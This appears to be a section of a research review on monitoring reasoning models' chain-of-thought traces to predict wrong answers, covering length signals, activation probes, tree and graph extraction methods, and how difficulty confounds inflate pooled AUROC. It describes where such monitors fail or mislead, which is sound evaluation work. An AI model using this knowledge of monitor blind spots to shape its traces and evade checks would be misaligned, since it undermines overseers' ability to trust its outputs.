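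Studies of coding agents, which are models that edit files and run tests to fix software, have found the same pattern. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) used runs by seven models on the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. The share of 16 other models that failed an issue predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.924, while classifiers trained on the text of the unfinished runs scored about 0.62. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studied collections of repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task. In one collection, a task's failure rate had an AUROC of 0.945 when runs from different tasks were pooled, but exactly 0.5 when runs were compared only with others of the same task.

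None of these difficulty scores could serve as a monitor, because each requires knowing whether other attempts at the problem were right. They show how much of a published AUROC could be explained by difficulty. Information available before a run is often a much weaker predictor of failure. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure from the text of the issue and the name of the software project, the pooled AUROC was only 0.598 on one collection and 0.616 on another. A trace that measures only difficulty can therefore still be useful.

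### What happened to an early-warning probe

Joey David reported in 2025 that a probe on a model's activations could predict from the first four tokens of a trace whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut reconstructed this result as closely as public data allowed, using 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems, and got a pooled AUROC of 0.849.

Bulut then scored the same probe within problems, using the 22 that had enough right and wrong attempts. Those 22 problems accounted for 94% of failures. The AUROC was 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527), so the probe did no better than guessing. It did little better at the other nine positions tested, up to 512 tokens. The pooled AUROC fell quickly, to 0.586 at 16 tokens and about 0.55 from 32 tokens on. Bulut attributes this to information about the question, which is still in the activations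 just after the prompt but fades as the model writes.

A probe trained on many problems at once might learn to recognize difficulty and miss a weaker signal about the attempt. To check this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations before training a new probe. The new probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.490 at four tokens, 0.556 at 32, and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Bulut also trained a separate probe for each problem. At four tokens, three of the 22 problems showed a strong signal, and the model rarely failed them. In two of the three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model answered without reasoning. A monitor that flags long traces would tend to rank these failures as the least likely to be wrong.

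Bulut also ran a preregistered test on two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. The baseline used the problem's difficulty rating, its topic, five simple counts from its text, and the name of the model. Bulut then added 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens, including entropy and how much the activations changed from token to token.

On 33 held-out runs, the added features raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The confidence interval for the gain was −0.054 to +0.167, so there was no clear improvement, but a fairly large one is still possible. For Gemma-4, the baseline already ranked all 16 runs perfectly, so the features had nothing to improve. Shi and Assunção's null result is firmer because they decided in advance to count a change of less than 0.02 as no difference. Adding any of 18 classifiers to issue difficulty and model identity changed the pooled AUROC by less than that.

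The decomposition applies to every monitor, but Bulut's test results do not, so they don't settle whether structural monitors work. The tests used activations and token-level signals from the start of the trace, in small models. They did not measure the length, branching or order of steps in a completed trace, and a trace's final length is still unknown at token 512. Bulut explicitly leaves open whether activations are more informative in larger models or at points where the model states an intermediate answer.

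Some evidence suggests that information about the attempt appears later in a run. On one collection of coding runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' classifier had a within-task AUROC of 0.517 after two turns and 0.653 after 20, although only the longer runs reached 20 turns. On another collection, its within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.5 throughout.

### What remains of length after adjusting for difficulty

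One way to adjust for difficulty is to compare only problems with similar difficulty ratings. Devic and colleagues did this with 10,000 questions from DeepMath-103K, a set of math problems with difficulty levels based on several GPT-4o ratings. They ran OpenThinker2-32B on the questions and computed the AUROC of trace length separately for each level. Correct traces were longer at each harder level, so length reflected difficulty. But length still predicted wrong answers better than chance within every level.

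This is good evidence that length measures more than GPT-4o's difficulty ratings. It is weaker evidence about individual attempts, because two questions at the same level can differ greatly in difficulty for OpenThinker2. If the two problems in the example shared a level, the AUROC within that level would still be 0.85. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that another measure of difficulty, such as expert ratings or how often models solve the problem, might track length more closely.

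Question fixed effects avoid this problem by comparing each attempt only with other attempts at the same question. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, generated 16 traces per question with each of ten models, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Let x be the length of attempt j at question i, and let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They subtracted each question's averages and computed the correlation between what was left:

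r = corr( xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ , yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ )

If a question is hard for every attempt, that difficulty changes only the question's averages, so the method removes its effect. The method also excludes questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, since the comparison needs both right and wrong answers. In the two-problem example, every trace is as long as the average for its problem, so the method would find no relation between length and accuracy.

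Feng and colleagues found that shorter real traces more often led to correct answers for most of the models, on both 300 competition math questions and the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. The relation also appeared in a regression with a separate baseline for each question. It was most consistent on the harder math questions. Results on the easier ones were mixed, and some of the DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces. The failed-step fraction, which is the share of steps that belong to abandoned attempts, was more consistently related to correctness than length was.

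A statistically significant correlation can still be too weak to help choose between attempts. Within-problem AUROC measures the strength of the signal more directly. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) sampled 16 attempts per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, and computed the AUROC of trace length for each problem that had both right and wrong answers. The average over problems was 0.715 on MATH-500 and 0.636 on GSM8K. These figures exclude traces that hit the token limit, so cut-off traces can't explain them.

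Length therefore contains some information about the particular attempt, but less than pooled figures near 0.9 suggest. The exact amount is uncertain because Mallappa's MATH-500 figure comes from one model and only 31 problems, and the GSM8K figure from 96 problems.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) also compared attempts at the same question. On math benchmarks, choosing the answer with the shortest trace instead of a random one raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gap in average accuracy between the shortest and longest traces was 34.5 points.

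*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared each trace's length with the average length of the correct traces for the same question. On questions the model sometimes solved, accuracy was highest for traces near that average or slightly shorter, and fell as traces got longer or shorter than that. Length made little difference on easy questions and on the hardest ones. This fits what Su and colleagues found when they ranked attempts by length.

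### Problems with the remedies

Within-problem evaluation only covers problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. On MATH-500, Mallappa left out 169 of 200 problems because the finished answers to each were either all correct or all wrong. The evaluation therefore doesn't measure whether a monitor catches errors on problems the model always fails, though a user would want to catch those errors too.

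The number of attempts also affects which problems qualify. If a model solves a problem with probability q, the chance of seeing both outcomes in r attempts is

1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ

If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 19% with four attempts and 56% with 16. Two studies that keep only problems with both right and wrong answers can therefore end up with quite different sets of problems if they sample different numbers of attempts, even with the same model and benchmark.

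They can also average problems differently. Mallappa gave every problem equal weight, while the decomposition weights each problem by its number of correct–wrong pairs. Under the decomposition, a problem with eight right and eight wrong attempts counts more than four times as much as one with 15 right and one wrong. In Bulut's probe experiment, the choice between two weightings made little difference. At four tokens, weighting by pairs gave 0.515, and giving more weight to problems with more failures gave 0.496.

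When there is only one attempt per problem, the remaining option is to compare against a question-only baseline. The researcher trains one classifier on information about the question and another on the same information plus features of the trace. If the second classifier does no better on new problems, the comparison provides no evidence that the trace adds anything. Bulut's preregistered test used this method.

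This comparison needs a strong baseline. If the baseline misses part of a problem's difficulty, the trace features can seem to measure the attempt when they are only measuring the difficulty it missed. The number of words in the question is a weak baseline, and a probe on the model's activations just after it has processed the question is a stronger one. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained such probes on trivia questions in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Before the model had generated any tokens, the probes predicted whether its answer would be right, and they also worked on other sets of factual questions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that probes of this kind predicted difficulty better than baselines using the question's words or length.

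Controlling for trace length does not fully control for difficulty. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) measured the geometric path of a model's activations as it wrote. On competitive programming problems, the shape of that path was still related to difficulty after the researchers removed the effect of length. A feature can therefore add information beyond length and still measure only how hard the problem is.

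Test sets that combine several models have another confound, because a monitor can score well by recognizing the weaker model. Shi and Assunção compared runs by different models on the same issue. Ranking the runs by each model's overall failure rate gave an AUROC of 0.72, while two representative classifiers that used the text of the run scored 0.60 to 0.61. The classifiers ranked the pair correctly 68% to 69% of the time when the generally weaker model had failed, but only about 42% of the time when the stronger model had failed, which suggests that they were mostly recognizing the model. Trace length can mislead in the same way, since some models write long traces for nearly everything. Comparing attempts by the same model at the same problem controls for both the model and the problem's difficulty.

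### When a difficulty signal is enough

A monitor that detects only how hard a problem is can still help a user decide which answers to check. In the two-problem example, a user who checked the ten answers with long traces would find eight of the nine errors. Pooled AUROC is a suitable measure here because the user is comparing answers to different problems. The monitor wouldn't help if all the problems were about equally hard, and it would be redundant if the question alone predicted difficulty just as well.

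Knowing how hard a question is can also show where more computation would be useful. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* used the token probabilities in the first 1,000 tokens of each attempt to decide how many attempts to make at a question. This generated 82% fewer tokens than always making 256 attempts, and accuracy fell by at most 0.33 percentage points with the same voting method.

A signal that measures only difficulty can't help choose among attempts at one problem, because it gives every attempt the same score. Trace length does better, but the gain may be small if the user can take a majority vote instead. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, using signals that included trace length, on eight model configurations and five benchmarks. The weighted vote was not significantly better than a plain majority in any of the 280 combinations, and the two methods gave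 the same answer 98.5% of the time.

These failures don't prove that the signals contain no information about the attempt. Suppose four of five attempts give the same wrong answer with a weight of 1 each, and the fifth gives the right answer with a weight of 2. The signal has ranked the attempts perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins the weighted vote by four to two. There may also be little room for improvement. In Mallappa's MATH-500 experiment, the majority answer was right on 92.0% of problems, and at least one of the 16 attempts was right on only 92.5%.

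Whether retrying flagged answers helps also depends on what the monitor has detected. Shi and Assunção imagine a model that solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A monitor that flags every hard task catches 90% of the failures, but a second attempt at one of those tasks succeeds only 10% of the time. The failures on easy tasks, which a retry would fix 90% of the time, go unflagged. Checking the flagged answers by hand would therefore find most of the errors, but rerunning the model on them would fix very few.

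## How is a trace turned into a tree or a graph?

Measuring branching or abandoned attempts is harder than counting tokens, because researchers first have to decide where each step begins and which earlier step it builds on. They make these decisions when they redraw the trace as a graph, in which each node is a step and each edge runs from one step to a later step that builds on it. A tree is a graph in which every node except the first, the root, has exactly one parent, so lines of reasoning can split but never merge.

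### The features of an eight-step trace

Suppose a model has to find how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. Its trace has eight steps:

1. It reads the problem.
2. It lists the 33 multiples of 3.
3. It lists the 20 multiples of 5.
4. It notices that some numbers, such as 15, are on both lists, and gives up on listing.
5. It returns to the problem and calculates that there are 33 multiples of 3.
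6. It calculates that there are 20 multiples of 5.
7. It calculates that there are 6 multiples of 15, which belong to both groups.
8. It computes 33 + 20 − 6 and answers 47.

Suppose each step continues the one before it, except step 5, which goes back to step 1. The tree then has two branches below the root. Steps 2 to 4 are the abandoned attempt, and steps 5 to 8 are the successful one.

| Feature | Definition | Value here |
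|---|---|---|
| Node count | Number of nodes | 8 |
| Depth | Edges on the longest path down from the root | 4 |
| Leaves | Nodes with no children | 2 (steps 4 and 8) |
| Internal nodes | Nodes with at least one child | 6 |
| Mean branching factor | Average number of children per internal node | 7/6 |
| Failed-step fraction | Share of nodes in abandoned attempts | 3/8 |

The failed-step fraction gives every step equal weight. If the model wrote out all 53 numbers in steps 2 and 3, the abandoned attempt might take up most of the text, but the fraction would still be 3/8.

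The review ratio is the share of a trace's characters in passages that check, restate or undo earlier work. It is computed from the text, not the tree. If the trace has 2,000 characters and its only such passage is the 300-character check in step 4, the review ratio is 0.15.

Some of these values depend on what an edge means. If an edge means that one step uses the result of another, steps 5, 6 and 7 each depend only on the problem, and step 8 depends on all three. The path from the problem to the answer then has two edges instead of four, but the failed-step fraction is still 3/8. A tree can't represent this, because step 8 would have three parents. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs instead of trees in its CoT2Graph method for this reason.

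### LCoT2Tree

*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LCoT2Tree, which builds a tree in five stages. The language model DeepSeek-V3 carries out the first, third and fourth.

1. The model condenses the trace into a sketch, a numbered list of its key steps without the backtracking and rechecking.
2. A program cuts the trace into "thoughts" at transition words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm".
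3. The model matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch.
4. The model compares each thought with the previous one and labels it as continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification.
5. A program inserts the thoughts into the tree in order.

The program adds each thought to the tree based on s, the first sketch step that the thought covers. If s is greater than the step of the latest node, the thought becomes a child of that node. Otherwise, the program goes back to the most recent node at step s − 1 and starts a new branch there. A thought that covers several steps becomes a chain of nodes, one per step.

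In Jiang and colleagues' example, the eighth thought covers steps 1, 2 and 3, and the latest node is at step 3. Because the thought's first step, 1, is not greater than 3, the program returns to the root, step 0, and adds a new branch of three nodes. The tree can therefore have more nodes than the trace has thoughts.

The labels from the fourth stage become edge types and don't affect where a thought is placed. The program chooses each thought's parent using only step number and recency, so it can put a thought that returns to an older attempt on a newer branch. The transition words also depend on the model. Jiang and colleagues had to add expressions such as "Let's check" and "Now" for Seed-1.5-Thinking-pro and Grok-3-mini-beta.

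The finished tree goes to a graph neural network, a classifier that repeatedly combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbors. One of each node's five numbers is the count of tokens written so far, so the classifier's input includes the trace's length as well as the tree's shape.

### Graphs written by a language model

Feng and colleagues replaced the separate stages with a single prompt. They gave each trace to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its own reasoning switched off, and had it write the trace as a graph in Graphviz, a text format that a program can turn into a diagram. Their instructions were roughly these:

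- Make one node for each distinct step, starting with the problem statement and ending with the final answer.
- Draw an edge from A to B only if B uses information from A.
- Start a new attempt from the step where it branches off, not from the dead end before it.
- Color successful steps light blue and failed attempts light pink.
- Include every attempt and keep the original order.

The failed-step fraction is the share of nodes that are pink. Feng and colleagues also computed more than a dozen other features, including the share of nodes with several inputs, which would always be zero in a tree.

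The review ratio comes from a separate pass that does not use the graph. A program cuts the trace into chunks wherever one of several dozen expressions appears, such as "Hold on" or "Let me double-check". Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, then labels each chunk as "progress" or "review", with the five chunks on either side as context. Progress chunks produce information that later steps rely on, while review chunks reread, check, restate or delete existing work.

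### Thought-trees

Fang and colleagues use a rule-based program that merges the trace's sentences into segments according to transition words, sentence length and the boundaries of code. The rules can split a single sentence into two nodes. In one of their examples, a segment ends with "First, let's analyze f1: f1(text)" and the next begins with "does:".

A language model then gives each segment one of seven labels: code analysis, mental execution, test generation, bug fixing, language mapping, high-level plan or empty. These labels go directly to the classifier and do not affect the tree.

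A language model builds the tree one segment at a time. Given the tree so far and the next segment, it returns the segment's parent and one of three relations between them. A continuation adds detail, evidence or clarification to the parent's idea. A contrast proposes a different or opposing idea, and a rephrase repeats the parent's idea in other words.

These definitions leave room for judgment. In the eight-step trace, step 5 could continue step 1, because it returns to the problem. It could also contrast with step 2, because it replaces listing with calculation. Both readings are reasonable, but the second makes the tree one level deeper.

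The failed-step fraction can't be computed from a thought-tree, because the tree doesn't mark which steps the model abandoned. A contrast records only that two ideas differ, and the model may later drop either one. Fang and colleagues used ten features of the tree, such as its depth and number of internal nodes, and 44 features from the text and the labels.

### Graphs from hidden states

*Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph without a second language model. It treats each line of a trace as a step and averages the reasoning model's activations over that line. It then groups the lines from all the problems in a dataset into 200 clusters by the similarity of their activations. Each cluster is a node, and the edges follow the order in which the trace visits the clusters.

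Each node in these graphs is a cluster of similar steps rather than a single step. One cluster contained mostly multiplications, another additions, and a third lines beginning with "Wait". If the model multiplies, adds and then multiplies again, the graph therefore contains a cycle, even if the model never returns to earlier work. The method needs the model's activations as well as the text.

### What extraction costs

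One of the traces that Fang and colleagues print in full has 65 segments. Building its thought-tree takes 130 calls to a language model, 65 to place the segments and 65 to label them. If each placement call includes the full text of the earlier segments, the model reads about 32 times the length of the trace over the course of those calls. For a trace with 65 thoughts, LCoT2Tree needs 64 calls for the labels alone, while Feng and colleagues' method builds the whole graph in one call.

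For a trace of n steps, CoT2Graph considers up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs of steps, or 2,080 pairs for 65 steps. It uses a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to judge the pairs, but Banfi and colleagues acknowledge that their number still limits the method's use on long traces. Jiang and colleagues likewise list the amount of computation among the limitations of LCoT2Tree. A user could instead use the same compute to generate more attempts and take a majority vote.

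### Do the graphs match the traces?

All the graphs that Claude wrote for Feng and colleagues compiled without error. This shows that the syntax was valid, but a graph with missing steps or the wrong colors would also compile.

The review labels have better support. Feng and colleagues labeled the chunks of 30 long traces themselves and compared the results with Maverick's, weighting each chunk by its number of characters:

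| | Maverick: review | Maverick: progress |
|---|---|---|
| Human: review | 53.8% | 10.2% |
| Human: progress | 1.2% | 34.8% |

Maverick and the human labels agree on 88.6% of characters, which the paper's text rounds to 90%. Random labels in the same proportions would agree on about 51%. Maverick missed about a sixth of the review text but rarely labeled progress as review, so it put the review ratio of these traces at 55%, compared with 64% in the human labels. A consistent bias like this matters little when comparing attempts by one model, but it could distort comparisons between models if Maverick misses more review in some writing styles than in others.

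Feng and colleagues report no similar comparison for the pink and blue nodes, which determine the failed-step fraction. Fang and colleagues don't report how often people agree with their trees either. The best evidence on whether language models can draw faithful graphs comes from other methods.

Extraction works well when the steps are easy to identify. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract trees from traces on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They compared the results with human-drawn trees by counting edits, the node insertions and deletions needed to turn one tree into the other:

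similarity = 1 − edits / (node count of the larger tree)

The average similarity was 0.943, or about one edit for every 18 nodes. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found a close match with human trees for a board game, where each node is a move with coordinates.

Extraction is harder on ordinary math. On traces from MATH-500, human judges accepted 81% of Zeng and colleagues' extractions for DeepSeek-R1 and 80% for QwQ-32B on the first try. In *HPFA* (2026), two annotators both accepted 44 of 50 finished graphs. Banfi and colleagues found 85.3% agreement with human labels on edge types, but they compared only 95 edges, so the margin of error is about seven percentage points. At that rate, about three edges in a 20-edge graph would differ from the human labels.

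How people check a graph affects its score. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), one person corrected a model's annotations of 30 traces instead of starting from scratch. The model's F1 score was 0.909 for node labels and 0.869 for edges. *ReasoningFlow* warns that independent human annotation would probably give lower agreement, since a reviewer can accept a reasonable choice they wouldn't have made themselves.

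### Would another extractor draw the same graph?

*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) tested most directly how reliably a model can extract a graph. Patel used GPT-5.4 to turn 750 diagnoses written by language models into graphs of symptoms, candidate diseases and the evidence linking them. Patel, a physician, checked 30 of the graphs and judged 98.4% of the edges correct. But when Claude Opus 4.7 extracted graphs from 20 of the same diagnoses, their average similarity to GPT-5.4's graphs was only 0.593, compared with 0.825 when the same model extracted a graph twice and 0.466 for graphs with randomly shuffled labels.

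So, measured from the shuffled level, graphs of the same trace from two different extractors are only about a third as similar as graphs from two runs of the same extractor. Extractors can be highly accurate and still agree little, because a trace can have several acceptable graphs. The similarity score also mixes structure with wording, so naming the same symptom differently lowers it. The result therefore doesn't show how much a feature such as depth would change with a different extractor. The traces were also explanations that the models wrote for the reader, not raw reasoning.

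The models in *HPFA* agreed more closely. A small model, Qwen3-8B, built graphs for 200 problems, and three other models repeated each stage. Agreement ranged from 76.3% to 92.2% and was lowest on whether two differently worded steps were equivalent. This decision affects the node count because merging two steps removes a node.

Even a single extractor can find different claims in the same trace from run to run. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the overlap across three extractions of the same trace, measured as shared claims divided by all distinct claims, averaged 0.89 for Kimi-K2 Thinking and 0.79 for DeepSeek V3.2. With about 25 claims per run, an overlap of 0.79 means that each of two runs contains roughly three claims that the other lacks. The paper's summary measures of the whole graph were still fairly stable.

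How much an extraction mistake changes a feature depends on the feature and the kind of mistake. If an extractor splits step 7 of the eight-step trace in two, the depth rises from 4 to 5 and the failed-step fraction falls from 3/8 to 3/9. If it instead misses the restart and attaches step 5 to step 4, the tree becomes a single chain with a depth of 7 and one leaf instead of two. Its similarity to the original tree is only 0.25 on Zeng and colleagues' measure, but the failed-step fraction doesn't change as long as steps 2 to 4 are still marked as failed.

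This is a reason to expect the failed-step fraction to be less fragile than depth, but the fraction depends entirely on the coloring. None of these studies compared the failed-step fractions that different extractors produce from the same traces. Until someone does, a monitor should run with the same extractor, prompt and splitting rules that were used to fit it. Replacing the extractor with a newer model could shift the features even if the reasoning model hasn't changed.

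### Does the extractor reveal its own view of the answer?

Random extraction mistakes usually make a feature a worse predictor. A more worrying possibility is that the extractor detects an error in the reasoning and draws the graph differently because of it. The feature would then predict wrong answers well, but partly because a second model had checked the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues and Banfi and colleagues hide the text from the classifier, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because the extractor has already processed the text.

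In LCoT2Tree, Jiang and colleagues tell DeepSeek-V3 to include only the "correct version" of each step in the sketch, with no errors. If the trace contains a mistake that the reasoning model never fixed, DeepSeek-V3 has to repeat it, repair it or leave it out. Its choice affects the numbering of the sketch, which determines the shape of the tree.

Feng and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that Claude did not have the correct answers and was asked to draw the graph, not to grade it. By "failed" they mean abandoned within the trace, so a trace can end in a wrong answer with every node blue, even when Claude can identify the answer as wrong. They add that Claude 3.7 was the weakest of their models at math, yet choosing attempts by its failed-step fractions improved the accuracy of all the others.

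This reply makes it unlikely that Claude solved the problems and colored the graphs to match. A smaller leak is still possible, because spotting a mistake can be easier than solving a problem. The prompt also describes the pink nodes only as "failed attempts", with no instruction to ignore errors that the reasoning model never noticed.

The original extraction prompts included the correct diagnosis, so Patel repeated 20 of the extractions without it. The two versions had a similarity of 0.862, at least as high as the 0.825 for repeating an extraction unchanged. Including the diagnosis therefore made little difference to these graphs, though GPT-5.4 may have inferred some of the diagnoses without being given them.

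A more decisive test would be to ask the extractor whether each answer is correct, then check whether the failed-step fraction still predicts errors among answers that received the same verdict. *ReasonOps* gives some reason to expect that it would. Models that reread their own traces could barely distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem, so an extractor with similar ability would have little information about correctness to leak into the failed-step fraction. But Claude was usually reading another model's trace, and it may be better at finding mistakes there.

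## Do branching and abandoned attempts predict errors better than length?

Classifiers that use a trace's branching usually predict wrong answers better than those that use only length. The gain is often only a few percentage points, and part of it may have little to do with branching. The failed-step fraction, the share of steps in abandoned attempts, has predicted errors more consistently than length has.

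### A tree classifier against a length cutoff

Jiang and colleagues tested LCoT2Tree on five reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, its distilled 32B version, QwQ-32B, Seed-1.5-Thinking-pro and Grok-3-mini-beta. They used the hardest level of MATH, the main set of GPQA science questions, LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). For each model and benchmark, they collected 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong responses, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They used four-fifths of the responses to train two classifiers, a logistic regression on response length and a graph neural network on the tree, and tested both on the rest. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models.

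| Benchmark | Length | Tree | Average gain (points) | Range of gains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 73.1% | 78.4% | 5.3 | 1.8 to 11.9 |
| GPQA | 65.0% | 69.8% | 4.8 | 3.3 to 6.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 80.6% | 81.6% | 1.1 | 0.05 to 1.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 60.0% | 72.5% | 12.5 | 7.2 to 15.2 |

The tree did better in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gain was 5.6 points, including a further test on the four benchmarks combined. The gains varied widely: prediction accuracy rose from 60.0% to 72.4% for the distilled 32B model on MMLU-Pro, but only from 81.75% to 81.80% for DeepSeek-R1 on LiveCodeBench.

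The comparison used a weak model of length. A logistic regression on one number amounts to a single cutoff, so it can't capture that very short and very long traces both tend to be wrong. In *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), keeping only the 2024 AIME responses under 10,000 words raised accuracy from 73.2% to 82.9%, but keeping only those under 8,000 words lowered it to 71.9%. A rule that favored medium lengths would have done better on those responses than any single cutoff.

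The graph neural network can learn such a rule, and its inputs include a running token count, so some of its advantage may come from using length better. A fairer test would give the same kind of network the token counts and the number of thoughts, but no information about branching.

The trees also contain information about the type of problem. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether a trace came from MATH or GPQA. The classifier using trees was right 83.5% of the time, while the one using length did no better than guessing. A network that can identify the problem type can learn a different length cutoff for each type, or learn which types the model tends to get wrong. This could partly explain why the gain was largest on MMLU-Pro, which mixes many subjects.

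All of these accuracies come from pooled evaluation, so they don't show how well a tree distinguishes two attempts at the same problem. The LiveCodeBench responses also came from only 167 problems, with 16 attempts at each, and Jiang and colleagues describe dividing the responses, not the problems, between training and testing. If they did so at random, the network was trained on other attempts at nearly every test problem. That can't have helped it much, however, since it gained least on LiveCodeBench.

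### How much of the gain comes from branching?

Banfi and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPQA with three smaller models and added their own method, CoT2Graph. LCoT2Tree beat length by 2.3, 5.3 and 1.6 percentage points, and CoT2Graph beat length by 4.6, 7.8 and 3.4. LCoT2Tree therefore beat length again, as it had in Jiang and colleagues' study, but by an average of 3.1 points instead of 4.8.

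For one of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Banfi and colleagues also tested classifiers that received only part of the graph:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Graph size, density and links per step (random forest) | 58.3% |
| Graph size, density and links per step (logistic regression) | 60.5% |
| Length | 65.9% |
| Full graph, with the types of link hidden | 66.1% |
| LCoT2Tree | 68.2% |
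| Averaged features of steps and links, ignoring which steps are linked | 68.4% |
| Full graph | 70.5% |

Simple counts of steps and links predicted errors less well than length did. When the network received every link but not its type, such as "inference" or "background", it did about as well as length. A network given the number and types of links at each step, but not which steps they connected, matched LCoT2Tree. So for this model, the kinds of relation between steps seem to matter at least as much as the shape of the graph. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B, assigned those types from the text of the steps, so the result depends on how it classified them.

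These comparisons are only suggestive. Each test set had 100 traces, and the standard deviation across the 11 ways of splitting the data was two to five points, as large as many of the differences. Banfi and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers only in the training data, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable with those of Jiang and colleagues.

Jaulmes and Alam (2026), in *LCoT-GV*, got a much worse result for structure. They used a small model to classify whether one step supports or contradicts another, built graphs from those classifications, and trained a network on 8,000 traces, half right and half wrong. The network's average accuracy was between 75% and 78% for the three models tested when it received a numerical summary of each step's text. The average fell to between 53% and 55% when it received only structural numbers, such as how many parents and children each step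 had, although accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 66% to 70%.

Jaulmes and Alam conclude that most of their method's success comes from meaning. That is probably right for their method, but the experiment may understate how well structure can predict errors. The structural numbers included each step's position in the trace, which reveals how many steps the trace has. A network that used this information well should have done about as well as a length classifier. Theirs scored 40.7% for one model on MMLU-Pro, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the training went badly.

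On coding tasks, Fang and colleagues tested length more thoroughly, using nine features that included word counts and the lengths of segments and sentences, but length was still not consistently reliable. Removing only the ten tree features made predictions worse for DeepSeek-R1's answers on SAFIM. This is better evidence for branching than a comparison with a single cutoff, because the classifier without the tree features still had the length and the type of each step.

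### Too many branches, or too few

Jiang and colleagues used a program called GNNExplainer to find out which parts of a tree led their classifier to predict a wrong answer. It gives each edge a weight that reflects its influence on the prediction. They sorted the heavily weighted parts of trees from wrong answers into four patterns:

- **Over-branching:** many explorations or checks start from one node.
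- **Step redundancy:** the model writes too many thoughts about the same step of the solution.
- **Direct reasoning:** the trace goes from one step to a much deeper one with almost no branching.
- **Skipped thinking:** the trace jumps several steps ahead without the analysis in between.

Wrong answers can therefore come with too much branching or too little. A rule that flags any trace with more than ten branches would miss the errors that follow direct reasoning, and lowering the limit would only flag more correct answers. A useful monitor would have to learn the normal range of branching, which probably depends on the task. Jiang and colleagues report that the distilled 32B model's trees are shallow with few branches on MMLU-Pro, but that on GPQA the model often returns to the same idea and branches from it repeatedly.

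The evidence for the four patterns is fairly thin. Jiang and colleagues counted them in 100 wrong responses from three benchmarks, but didn't report how often they appear in correct responses. If over-branching appeared in 60% of wrong responses, for example, it would be a good warning sign if only 20% of correct responses had it, but useless if 60% did. GNNExplainer also only explains the classifier's prediction, not why the language model made a mistake.

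Other studies have mostly found more branching or repetition in wrong traces than in right ones. *TRACES* (2026) found that, on MATH-500, wrong traces had more loops and a more varied mix of step types. Long traces have more room for loops, so length may explain part of this difference. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests how well models infer explanations from evidence, found more branching and backtracking near the middle of wrong traces, averaged over eight models. Banfi and colleagues' classifier relied more on steps that combine many earlier lines of reasoning when it predicted a wrong answer.

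An ordinary mistake may not change the tree's structure. Jiang and colleagues found wrong answers with well-structured traces in which the model had misread the problem or made a calculation error. To locate such mistakes, Banfi and colleagues trained a network to classify individual steps from the graph. It recognized 66.5% of the redundant steps but only 7.9% of the steps that another model had labeled as containing an error.

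### Abandoned attempts

Feng and colleagues tested length, the failed-step fraction and the review ratio by comparing attempts at the same question. Their math problems came from HARP, a collection of US competition problems.

A lower failed-step fraction was associated with correct answers in all ten models, on both HARP and GPQA-Diamond. A lower review ratio, like shorter length, was associated with correct answers in most models. On math, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces with more rechecking were more often correct. A monitor trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces to treat rechecking as a sign of error would therefore tend to flag the Claude math traces that are more likely to be correct.

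Branching alone predicted errors less well than the failed-step fraction. The other graph features Feng and colleagues tested, including the average number of links leaving each step, had much weaker correlations with correctness, and most were significant only on math. On math, the shortest path from the problem to the answer tended to be longer when the answer was right, in nearly all the models. Complicated reasoning is thus not in itself a sign of error, at least when each step contributes to the answer.

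These results don't show how much the failed-step fraction improves predictions beyond length alone, because Feng and colleagues tested each feature separately and abandoned attempts make a trace longer. If two traces for the same question were equally long, the one with more failed steps might still be more likely to end in a wrong answer, but testing that would require a statistical model that includes both features.

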